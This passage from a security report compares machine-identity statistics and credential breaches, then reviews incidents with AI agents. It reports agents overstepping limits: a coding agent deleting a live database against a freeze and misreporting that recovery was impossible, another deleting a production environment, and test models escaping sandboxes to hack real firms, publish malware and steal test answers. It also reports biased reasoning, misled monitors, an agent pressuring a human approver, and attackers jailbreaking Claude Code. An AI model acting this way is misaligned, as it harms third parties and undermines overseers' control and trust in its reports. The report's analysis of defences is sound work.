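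Even with these inflated counts, Microsoft has far fewer agents per person than the surveys suggest. Respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey reported an average of 79 agents for every human identity. Microsoft had 500,000 registered agents and at least 58,000 people, the number who used Cowork, so it had at most about nine registered agents per person. The registry may miss short-lived sub-agents and some agents on laptops, but it would still be odd if a company that sells tools for making agents had only a ninth as many per person as the average organisation. The survey's average is probably much too high, or its respondents counted something very different.

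*BeyondTrust warns of 467% rise in enterprise AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company's own analysis found a 466.7% increase in agents over a year, and that some organisations had more than 1,000. BeyondTrust defines agents broadly, including AI-driven identities across cloud services and business applications. The percentage means little without the starting number, because a rise from 3 agents to 17 would also be 466.7%. The figure of 1,000 is more informative. BeyondTrust presents it as striking for a whole organisation, but at 79 agents per human identity, a company with 13 people would reach it.

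### The ratios compared

| Source | Year | Machine identities per human | Method | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk | 2022 | 45 | Survey | Respondents' estimates of all machine identities |
| CyberArk | 2025 | 82 | Survey | The same |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2026 | 109 | Survey | Estimates of service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities and AI agents |
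| Entro Security | 2024 (first half) | 92 | Customers' systems | Non-human identities, including service accounts, bots and automation tools |
| Entro Security | 2025 (first half) | 144 | Customers' systems | The same |
| Veza | 2024 | 17 | Customers' systems | Non-human identities per human worker |
| Veza | 2025 | 17 | Customers' systems | Service accounts, keys, tokens, certificates, bots and other automation |
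| Sysdig, all organisations | 2025 | 45 | Customers' clouds | Service accounts per user account |
| Sysdig, without extreme cases | 2025 | 35 | Customers' clouds | Service accounts per user account |
| Sysdig | 2026 | About 35 | Customers' clouds | Non-human share of managed cloud identities |

Every source in the table found many more machine identities than humans. The ratio rose in the surveys and in Entro's data but stayed roughly level in Veza's and Sysdig's. Machine identities could still be growing fast where the ratio is level, if human accounts are growing at a similar rate.

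There is better evidence that the number of machine identities is growing. Entro's 44% could partly reflect new customers, but Microsoft's count of its own agents increased about fivefold in four months, and better detection is unlikely to explain all of that. The number also matters more than the ratio to anyone reviewing these identities. Even at 17 to 1, the lowest ratio in the table, a company with 1,000 employees has 17,000 machine identities to check.

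## Incidents involving service accounts, keys and tokens

The best evidence of what happens when an organisation overlooks a credential comes from the reports that companies and their investigators publish after a break-in. For five incidents between 2023 and 2025, these reports are detailed enough to show which credential the attackers used, who was responsible for it and, in most cases, which check failed.

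### Cloudflare, November 2023

In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta's systems and obtained credentials belonging to one of its customers, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack. Cloudflare announced that month that its response team had identified the full extent of the compromise and contained it. Cloudflare planned to replace every credential the attackers might have taken.

Cloudflare's staff replaced all but four of thousands of credentials. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, lists the four as a token that gave an outside service remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software (its internal wiki, bug tracker and code store), a service account with administrator rights over the bug tracker, a service account for the source code, and an account for a separate environment in Amazon's cloud. Staff left these four unchanged because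 they believed that nothing used them.

The belief that the credentials were unused was wrong. It was also a poor reason to keep them, since cancelling an unused credential does no harm. Still, the review was careful by most standards. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the staff handled 99.8% of the credentials correctly.

The attackers began testing the credentials on 14 November and got into the Atlassian software the next day. On 16 November they used the bug-tracker account to create a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and on 22 November they installed remote-control software. Nobody at Cloudflare reacted until the following day, when the attackers added the bug-tracker account to an administrators' group. This triggered an automatic alert within two minutes, and an analyst disabled the bug-tracker account 35 minutes later. It had remained usable for 36 days after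 the theft.

The attackers opened 202 wiki pages and 36 bug-tracker tickets, including some about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They also viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server they controlled, though Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies left the company. Firewall rules and physical security keys kept them out of other systems.

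Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the attackers and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. Much of its technical staff worked on this until 5 January. Cancelling the four credentials in October would have taken a few minutes, plus the time to fix anything that stopped working.

### Microsoft, January 2024

On 12 January 2024, Microsoft's security team discovered that a hacking group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had got into the company's email. The group got in through a machine identity, an old test application. Applications registered in Microsoft's directory can sign in and hold permissions much as service accounts can.

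Microsoft (2024) explains that the attackers guessed the password of an account that had no second login check. The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that the company did not use for real work. They found a test application there with high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used this application to grant their own applications permission to open mailboxes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reports that the mailboxes included those of some senior leaders.

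The test tenant should have been watched by the team that set it up and by whoever reviewed access to the corporate systems. Microsoft says that company policy would require the second login check if the same team set up the tenant today, but the policy had evidently not been applied to the existing tenant. An access review should also have caught the application, since a test program rarely needs high-level access to a company's real systems. Microsoft does not say whether anyone held such a review or how old the application was, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had been open to misuse.

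Microsoft's investigators found the attackers by reading logs, but the attackers had already reached the mailboxes. Searching for known hostile addresses was useless because the attackers had sent their traffic through ordinary home internet connections. The investigators instead examined records of mailbox access and drew on their knowledge of the group's habits, which analysts at few other organisations have.

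Microsoft afterwards advised its customers to review the permissions of every identity, and to be most suspicious of powerful ones that nobody recognises or uses. Such a review would have exposed Microsoft's own test application. Microsoft also recommended limiting programs that read email to the mailboxes they need.

### BeyondTrust and the US Treasury, December 2024

BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, warned Okta in early October 2023 about the breach that later affected Cloudflare. Its Remote Support product lets a help desk control an employee's computer from a distance. BeyondTrust runs the product in the cloud for its customers and used an API key to manage the underlying systems.

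*BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports BeyondTrust's final findings that attackers exploited an unknown flaw in another company's application to reach part of a BeyondTrust account in Amazon's cloud. There they obtained a key that worked in a second Amazon account, which ran Remote Support. They used the key to reset passwords on the systems of 17 customers.

Only BeyondTrust could monitor this key. Someone reviewing access at the US Treasury, one of the 17, might have seen that BeyondTrust's product could control the department's computers, but not the key or where BeyondTrust kept it. The failure was probably in the initial approval of the key. Companies keep separate cloud accounts so that a break-in at one does not spread to the other, and keeping a key to the second account where an intruder in the first can reach it defeats that purpose.

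Cybersecurity Dive reports that BeyondTrust noticed odd activity at one customer on 2 December and revoked the key three days later, after establishing that the attackers had reached several customers. It told the Treasury on 8 December, three days after revoking the key. In a letter to the Senate's banking committee, the Treasury Department (2024) wrote that the attackers had reached some employees' workstations and unclassified documents, and attributed the attack to a group backed by the Chinese state.

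BeyondTrust suspended the affected systems, gave the affected customers replacements and fixed two flaws it had found in its products during the investigation. The Treasury's service went offline. *BeyondTrust Remote Support SaaS Service Security Investigation* (Cashin, 2024) also announced a security update for all customers using the company's cloud remote-access products.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

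Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It sends the information it collects to a company's other software, often Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. Each company that set up this connection granted Drift an OAuth token, which Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored.

The attackers were inside Salesloft's systems for months before they used its customers' tokens. Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and summarises the findings in its *Trust Center*. Suspicious activity began on 22 March 2025. The attackers used personal access tokens, which stand in for a person's login to the code-hosting site GitHub, to search Salesloft's code for more secrets. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin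 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used these tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them all on 20 August.

Monitoring failed at Salesloft, where nobody stopped the attackers between March and August. It is harder to identify a check that failed at Salesloft's customers. A manager reviewing access there would have seen a connection that had a clear purpose and was used by the chatbot every day, and would have been right to approve it.

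Cloudflare was again among the victims, and it published the most detailed timeline. Cloudflare (2025) found that the attackers logged in to its Salesforce records on the evening of 12 August, spent several days working out what was there, and on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in a little over three minutes. An analyst watching live would have had almost no time to stop the copying, although the logins in the four and a half days before it gave some warning. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August, six days after the theft.

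A Google analyst quoted by CyberScoop said more than 700 organisations may have lost data. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials, and saw them search the stolen records for cloud keys and passwords. Support cases are a good place to find these because customers paste keys into messages when they ask for help. Cloudflare searched its own stolen cases with custom tools and found 104 of its customers' API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

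Salesloft revoked the OAuth tokens centrally, so customers who had connected Drift through OAuth were protected without having to act. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. Salesloft also stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub and reduced permissions across its systems.

Cloudflare now replaces the credentials for its Salesforce connections every week. If it had done so in August, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of a replacement between the attackers' first login and the theft. But the attackers could have copied everything on the first evening, and they might have stolen the new token from Salesloft too.

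### The Shai-Hulud worm, November 2025

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. It infected packages on npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers download ready-made code. When a computer installed an infected package, the worm collected the credentials stored on that computer and posted them publicly on GitHub. If any of the credentials allowed publishing on npm, the worm also released infected versions of their owner's packages. The first wave came in September 2025 and a larger one on 24 November.

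In the November wave, attackers exploited a flaw in an automated process that PostHog, a software company, used to assign reviewers to code changes. Aikido, a security company, found that the process could run code submitted by strangers, and that PostHog had added the faulty version to its code on 11 September, 74 days before the attack. ilert's *Postmortem Library*, which summarises PostHog's report, describes how the attackers used the flaw to obtain a bot's access token and then PostHog's npm publishing credentials.

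Postman, which makes tools for software developers, was a later victim. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Chehab traces the damage to an npm token that belonged to a bot account and could publish a number of Postman's packages. npm has a setting that refuses tokens and requires a second login check, so that a person has to confirm each release. This is one of the few forms of action approval for ordinary software. The teams responsible had not switched it on for 17 of the packages that the token could publish.

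At 9 p.m. Pacific time on 23 November, an automated build at Postman installed a package infected with a worm. Within about 15 minutes, the worm had used a token to publish three infected versions of each of 17 packages. Employees noticed the strange releases just after midnight and revoked the token 27 minutes later, about three hours after the worm had finished publishing. Chehab writes that the infected packages were available for about six hours, although the times in the same report imply nearly eleven.

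Another victim, Trigger.dev, found out by luck when its engineers, on a call about an unrelated fault, saw a proposed code change close by itself, followed by a burst of notifications.

The delay at Postman affected many other companies. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, attributes more than 60% of the infections that Wiz could trace to two packages, one from Postman and one from another project, AsyncAPI.

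Most infected machines had nobody sitting at them, so no one would have seen a warning or a request for permission. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, analysed 6,943 of the machines and classed 59% as build runners, which assemble and test software automatically. GitGuardian's earlier figure of about 20% covered only GitHub's runners. Wiz, using its own rough method, classed just 23% of infections as being on developers' machines.

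The leak also shows the value of expiry dates. Of the secrets that Wiz confirmed had been valid, more than half, roughly 5,000, were tokens designed to expire quickly. By 1 December, a week after the attack began, only 25 of these still worked. More than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked despite heavy publicity, because somebody had to revoke each one. Short-lived tokens sharply reduce what a thief can do with stolen credentials later, but they would not have prevented the spread, since the worm needed only about 15 minutes at Postman.

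Some owners may not have known they had credentials to revoke. The worm sometimes posted one victim's secrets under another victim's GitHub account, so a company could search its own account and find nothing. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* links the stolen data to 1,195 organisations and reports that some powerful credentials still worked more than 72 hours after the attack became public.

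After the attack, Postman let only four administrators publish packages and switched on the stricter npm setting everywhere. It then gave its teams a way to publish in which npm accepts a release only from that package's own build process. Having a person confirm each release was a temporary measure until automation could do the job more safely.

### Whether more reviewers would have helped

The failures fall into five groups, and extra reviewers would have helped with some much more than with others.

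| Failure | Where it happened | Would more reviewers have helped? | What would probably have helped more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew the credential was there | Tokens in Cloudflare's support cases; many secrets on infected build runners | No, because it was on no list | Automatic searches for secrets; expiry dates |
| Staff had created the identity, but nobody looked after it | Microsoft's test application | Perhaps, if someone had listed it for review | Narrower permissions; a named owner; a date for deletion |
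| Staff knew about the credential and wrongly judged it harmless | Cloudflare's four unreplaced credentials | Yes, if they had questioned the exceptions | A rule to revoke everything the attackers might have taken |
| A supplier held the credential | Drift's tokens; BeyondTrust's key | Hardly, at the customer | Limits on where a token works; separate keys for each customer |
| Staff knew about the credential and used it, but it could do too much | Postman's publishing token | When someone set it up | Credentials tied to one build process |

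The 2023 Cloudflare incident is the best case for having a second reviewer. The reviewer would only have had to look at the few credentials, out of thousands, that colleagues wanted to leave unchanged, and ask how they knew that nothing used them. Expiry dates would have worked nearly as well without anyone's attention. The attackers first succeeded in logging in to the Atlassian software 28 days after the theft. If each credential had lasted 30 days and been stolen at a random point in its life, the chance that it still worked on the 28th day would have been about 1 in 15.

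It is less clear that key expiry would have protected Microsoft. Someone who takes over an account that manages an application can often issue a new key for it, so an expired key might have delayed the attackers only briefly. But the test application would have been almost useless to them without its access to the corporate systems. An inventory would have helped only if someone had used it to ask why a test program had such access. Automatic deletion on a set date would have removed the application even if everyone had forgotten it.

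If BeyondTrust had used a separate key for each customer, a thief with one key could have reached fewer customers, but this would not have helped if all 17 keys had been stored in the same place. The company's staff were also slow to act, taking three days from the first odd activity to revoke the key. More analysts might have shortened that time, but BeyondTrust has not said whether it lacked people or needed the three days to understand what was happening.

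Okta was also a Drift customer, and its report *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes attempts to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce records. The attempts failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the same kind of restriction protected the company again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from another supplier, Gainsight. Both suppliers had made their address ranges available beforehand, so other customers could have restricted connections in the same way.

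Okta sells identity software and has an interest in this story, but its account is believable because the failed attempts matched the attack details Google published. The restriction took Okta considerable effort to set up, many software suppliers do not offer it, and it would not stop an attacker who sent requests from the supplier's own servers. Once in place, though, it blocks a stolen token even if no reviewer notices the theft.

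### What published incidents leave out

These cases cannot show how often human checks fail, because companies publish their failures but almost never their successes. If a manager deletes an old service account during a routine review, and an attacker would have found it a month later, nobody reports the success because nobody knows about it. The public learned that Cloudflare had handled thousands of credentials correctly only because it mishandled four others. Okta did publish a success, but the attack was already widely known, and the success came from a technical restriction rather than a review.

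Victims also choose what to disclose, and they write partly to reassure customers. In early September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. In a later summary, Salesloft identified the tokens the attackers used but still did not explain how they obtained them. If an employee carelessly approved something, the most important human failure in the case is missing from the record. Cloudflare appears twice here partly because it publishes unusually detailed incident reports. A company with poor logs could not write such a report even if it wanted to.

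The remedies look easier in hindsight than they were at the time. Before the attack, Microsoft's dangerous test application was one entry among a great many, and a reviewer would have needed to give the same attention to all the harmless ones. Investigators or victims blamed government-backed groups for the 2023 attack on Cloudflare and the attacks on Microsoft and BeyondTrust, and such groups have the time to try another way in. An expiry date or a narrower permission would have closed the route they took but might not have kept them out.

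## Incidents in which AI agents used the credentials

In the break-ins at Cloudflare, Microsoft and the US Treasury, people decided what to do with the stolen credentials, and even the Shai-Hulud worm only followed steps its creators had written. An AI agent with a credential can choose an action that nobody planned, not even the person who gave it the credential.

An AI agent's use of credentials can cause harm in three situations. The agent can misuse access that someone gave it on purpose. It can find and use access that nobody meant it to have. Or an attacker can run an agent that searches for other people's credentials and uses them. Reviewing identities helps least in the first situation, because the account may have a known owner, a clear purpose and approved permissions.

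### Damage done with valid permissions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then replied that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

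Lemkin complained publicly that the agent had ignored a direct instruction. He had declared the freeze only in conversation with the agent, and no database setting enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, agreed that the deletion was unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced remedies that did not depend on the agent following instructions better. Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, and would add a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but change nothing.

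In a second case, the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, fix a problem in December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and a service that customers use was disrupted for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool or manual command could have caused the same problem. It added that the outage affected only the service that shows customers their cloud costs, and only in one region.

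Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but that doesn't explain why the outage happened when it did. An engineer can have excessive permissions for years without causing harm, because most engineers would consider it a terrible idea to delete a live environment to fix a fault. The same permissions become more dangerous when an agent uses them and treats deletion as one option among several. Both sides also have reasons to favor their own accounts, since Amazon sells Kiro and employees who dislike a tool may be quick to blame it.

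Amazon afterwards required a second engineer to review access to production systems, the ones customers depend on. It evidently didn't think that fixing one engineer's permissions was enough without an added human check.

An access review could have shown in advance that Replit's agent could write to a live database, or that the Amazon engineer's role was too broad, but not that either deletion would happen. Coding agents often need to delete things, and permission to delete a useless test table can look the same as permission to delete the customer records, so only a person or a program checking the particular command could have told them apart.

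### Test agents that reached real companies

The best-documented cases of AI agents gaining access they were not meant to have occurred in safety tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Semafor reports that the agents broke into at least five companies in all and eventually stole the answers to the test they were taking. According to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent had carried out the entire intrusion. The company closed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected systems.

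Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found among 141,006 test runs. In each incident, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

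Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it broke in, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the system was unrelated to the exercise.

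Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, to get a fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran it instead. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into more of the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour.

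Nobody stopped any of these attacks while they were happening. The earliest of the three incidents took place in April, and Anthropic's staff found it about three months later, on 24 July. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It dated from January, and Anthropic had missed it in its first search and found it only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

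Other AI developers had similar problems. Meta said in August that a mistake in setting up a test had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The models reportedly took no information. *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* (Menon) reports that they got in by guessing passwords and using leaked login details.

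Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so the three failures to contain the models are not independent, and Irregular's practices may explain all of them. The cases are better evidence about the models, because models from all three developers attacked real organisations when given a similar opportunity.

### Whether to blame the agent or the set-up

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated and had arguably been reasonable to believe it. McKerchar similarly argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for Sophos, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases were mainly about containment, and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome.

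By September Anthropic thought its models shared the blame. Anthropic had too readily believed Claude's references to a simulation. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the attack, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

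Anthropic also replayed parts of the attack with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, clearer signs of a real network raised how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It gave up the plan completely only when a line of output stated that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

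In another experiment, which bears directly on Lemkin's complaint about Replit, Anthropic inserted a reminder that Claude must not touch any system outside its task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more steps since reading it. An instruction at the start might have worked better, because these reminders came when the attack was already under way. Still, a rule that weakens this quickly is no substitute for a permission, which applies the same way to every request.

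Anthropic was judging its own product, largely with other AI models as graders, and it later hired METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Anthropic's replays started partway through an attack, so they may exaggerate how often Claude would behave this way if it started from the beginning. But the company had little to gain from moving the blame from a contractor's settings to its own models, which makes the September account more credible than the July one.

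In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack.

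These models tried to hack something because they had been instructed to, and they ran without the safeguards of the released versions. An agent in an accounts department doesn't have the same task or the same freedom but, like the test agents, it will look for another way when the obvious one is blocked. McKerchar's advice to contain agents is also harder to follow outside a laboratory because, as Semafor points out, most commercial AI is already connected to the internet.

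### Agents that work for outsiders

An agent run by an attacker may be doing what its user wants. In 2025 hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. They got around its safeguards by posing as a security company doing defensive tests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent picked out valuable databases, collected login details and sorted the stolen data with little human supervision. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them and informed the victims.

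The targets can be much smaller than a government department. Datadog has described an AI bot that probed open-source software projects for ten days. It may be hackerbot-claw, which Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026) says attacked the automated build systems of projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and the security company Aqua Security. Hackerbot-claw stole tokens and took over the code repository of Trivy, a popular security scanner. An agent can go further in such systems than the Shai-Hulud worm did, because it can adapt its attack to each project's configuration.

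In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral targeted Anthropic with AI agents, under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cathedral, which was founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its agents found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through sales, personnel and administration software made by other companies. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

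Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic also said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the search.

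Outsiders cannot settle most of this, because neither side has named the software or the weaknesses. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The weakness resembles the one that exposed Drift's customers, since in both cases a supplier's software provided a route to a company's data.

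*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access "the same day". This is much faster than the detection of Anthropic's own test agents. But the statement doesn't make clear whether "the same day" means the day of the alert or the day of the report, and Cathedral had already seen salary data before it lost access.

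### Which checks could have caught them

| Situation | Cases | Checking identities | Checking actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misuses access that someone gave it | Replit; Amazon | Can narrow the permissions beforehand, but cannot tell a good deletion from a bad one | Can stop the harmful command |
| An agent finds access that nobody meant it to have | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google tests | Shows the agent's owner nothing, because the access is on no list; can help the victim close the way in | Can show the agent's owner that it has left its task |
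| An attacker's agent uses stolen access | The 2025 campaign; hackerbot-claw | Can cancel the credential, let it expire or limit where it works | Can reveal unusual use, if someone reacts in time |

A victim cannot easily distinguish a test agent that has strayed outside its test from an attacker's agent, so the victim's remedies are the familiar ones. The security company whose scanner ran Claude's package would have seen someone using its valid credentials from outside, whatever the reason. Claude's other victims had weak passwords and entry points that required no credential, and ordinary checks of identities can find both. Least privilege might also have protected the security company, because a scanner that runs untrusted code has no obvious need for credentials to a live database.

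A list of Claude's access could not have shown the agent's owner the 15 systems that ran its package in the PyPI incident. Before the test, the list would have shown access to a few simulated machines. The 15 systems fetched the package themselves, and Claude never contacted them or knew of them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler contrasts this incident with an earlier case in which an agent escaped and reached systems where it could sign in. For that kind of case, the firm says, the owner should know what an agent can reach, control its credentials and monitor its outgoing traffic.

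Someone watching the actions would have had plenty of time to intervene. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package within its first 70 actions but only succeeded after about 1,400 of its 1,881 actions. Anthropic's test runs each lasted at least 10 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the decision and the publication. In that time, the model tried to find money to pay for a phone number. A person reading the log would surely have found that odd for a model supposedly working without internet access, but this was one of 141,006 runs.

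Automated monitors could read all of them, and Anthropic tested several on the records of the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The checker that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three main incidents. These results are encouraging, though incidents that have already been studied are easier to catch than new ones.

Another set of monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitors treated that description as true. A person asked to approve an action can be misled in the same way if the prompt relies on the agent's explanation. For example, a reviewer might question "create an account on PyPI" but see no harm in "register a test account in the simulated registry." Approval prompts are safer when they show the command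 and the system it affects before the agent's explanation.

An agent can also pressure a human reviewer directly. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations during its tests. The institute had given them internet access deliberately and switched off some safeguards. Ortutay reports that one agent invented online identities and used them to press a person to approve malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

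## Breach statistics and the tracking of leaked secrets

Incident reports show how a forgotten key or a badly supervised agent can cause harm, but not how often this happens. If more machine identities mean more harm, breaches should have become more common as the identities multiplied. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), one of the broadest public collections of cases, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, a US telecommunications company that also sells security services, counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. Nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, supplied the data, so the figures depend less on managers' memories than survey figures do.

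Verizon had never analysed so many breaches in one report, but it had also recruited more contributors and was collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, so the higher total doesn't show that breaches became more common. The shares of different kinds of breach are more useful than the total, although the wider collection affects the shares too.

### How the attackers got in

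Attackers exploited a software flaw as their first step in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse, the use of someone else's login details, fell from 22% to 13%. Both figures exclude breaches caused by staff errors or by insiders misusing their access.

Part of the fall occurred because Verizon began to list pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, usually in a live conversation, as a separate first step. This moved some breaches out of the credential abuse category. Without the change, credential abuse's share would have been 16%. The bulk collection may explain some of the remaining fall, because a gang that uses one software flaw against hundreds of companies can add hundreds of breaches to the software category.

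Sophos (2026) studied 661 cases from its own incident response and monitoring work over the same twelve months, and announced that identity attacks dominate. This conflicts with Verizon's result less than it seems to, because the ranking depends on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Adding phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%) to Verizon's 13% gives 35%, so attacks that began with a login or a deceived person outnumbered those that began with a software flaw. Neither company's headline figure is specifically about programs' credentials, and Sophos's advice includes phishing-resistant login checks, which protect people.

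Attackers also abuse credentials after gaining initial access. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method in the comparison. In about two-thirds of those breaches, the attackers must have got in some other way and used credentials later. GitGuardian's *Initial Access Changed, the Attack Path Did Not* (2026) correctly cites the 39% figure in an argument about API keys, OAuth tokens and service accounts, but Verizon does not say how many of the breaches involved any of these.

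Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. Verizon discusses the theft of Drift's tokens as an example, but the category is much wider and includes attacks on flaws in suppliers' products. Many breaches that began with a software flaw therefore also count as third-party breaches, so the two increases partly overlap. Verizon blames many of the prominent cloud incidents of 2025 on missing login checks, poor credential rotation or excessive permissions for users and service accounts, but gives no separate figure for service accounts.

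### Why machine credentials are hard to find in the data

Verizon's breach statistics count stolen passwords and stolen machine tokens together as the use of stolen credentials. One attacker might sign in to a company's email with a password that an employee also used on a hacked shopping site, while another might find the backup program's token in a log file and use it to copy the database. Verizon often cannot tell where attackers obtained the credentials, so it would struggle to separate the two kinds of breach. Its tables include a data type called "Secrets", but this appears to mean trade secrets.

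Ranking breaches by their first step can also obscure a machine credential that attackers used to do most of the damage. The BeyondTrust attackers exploited a software flaw before they found the API key, so their breach would count as a software-flaw breach. A company that looks only at the 31% and 13% figures might spend its money on patching and leave a similar key where attackers could find it.

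Like the surveys, Verizon's data omit breaches that nobody detected. They also omit those that never reached one of its contributors. Thefts of machine credentials are probably left out more often than breaches that are easy to notice, such as ransomware attacks, because an attacker using a valid key can look like the program that normally uses it.

The data also do not show how many organisations or keys were at risk. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that a share of breaches is not an organisation's chance of being breached, because the data exclude organisations that were not breached. The same problem applies to identities. If attackers misused 100 out of a million keys one year and 150 out of two million the next, the number of misused keys would have grown by half while the risk for each key fell by a quarter. Calculating that risk requires both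 the number of misused keys and the total number of keys, and Verizon's report contains neither.

AI agents have added little to these figures so far. The period covered ended in October 2025, before the test agents described above broke into real companies. Verizon predicts that attackers will probably use service and machine accounts as agents become more common, so it advises paying special attention to those accounts.

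### More secrets in public code

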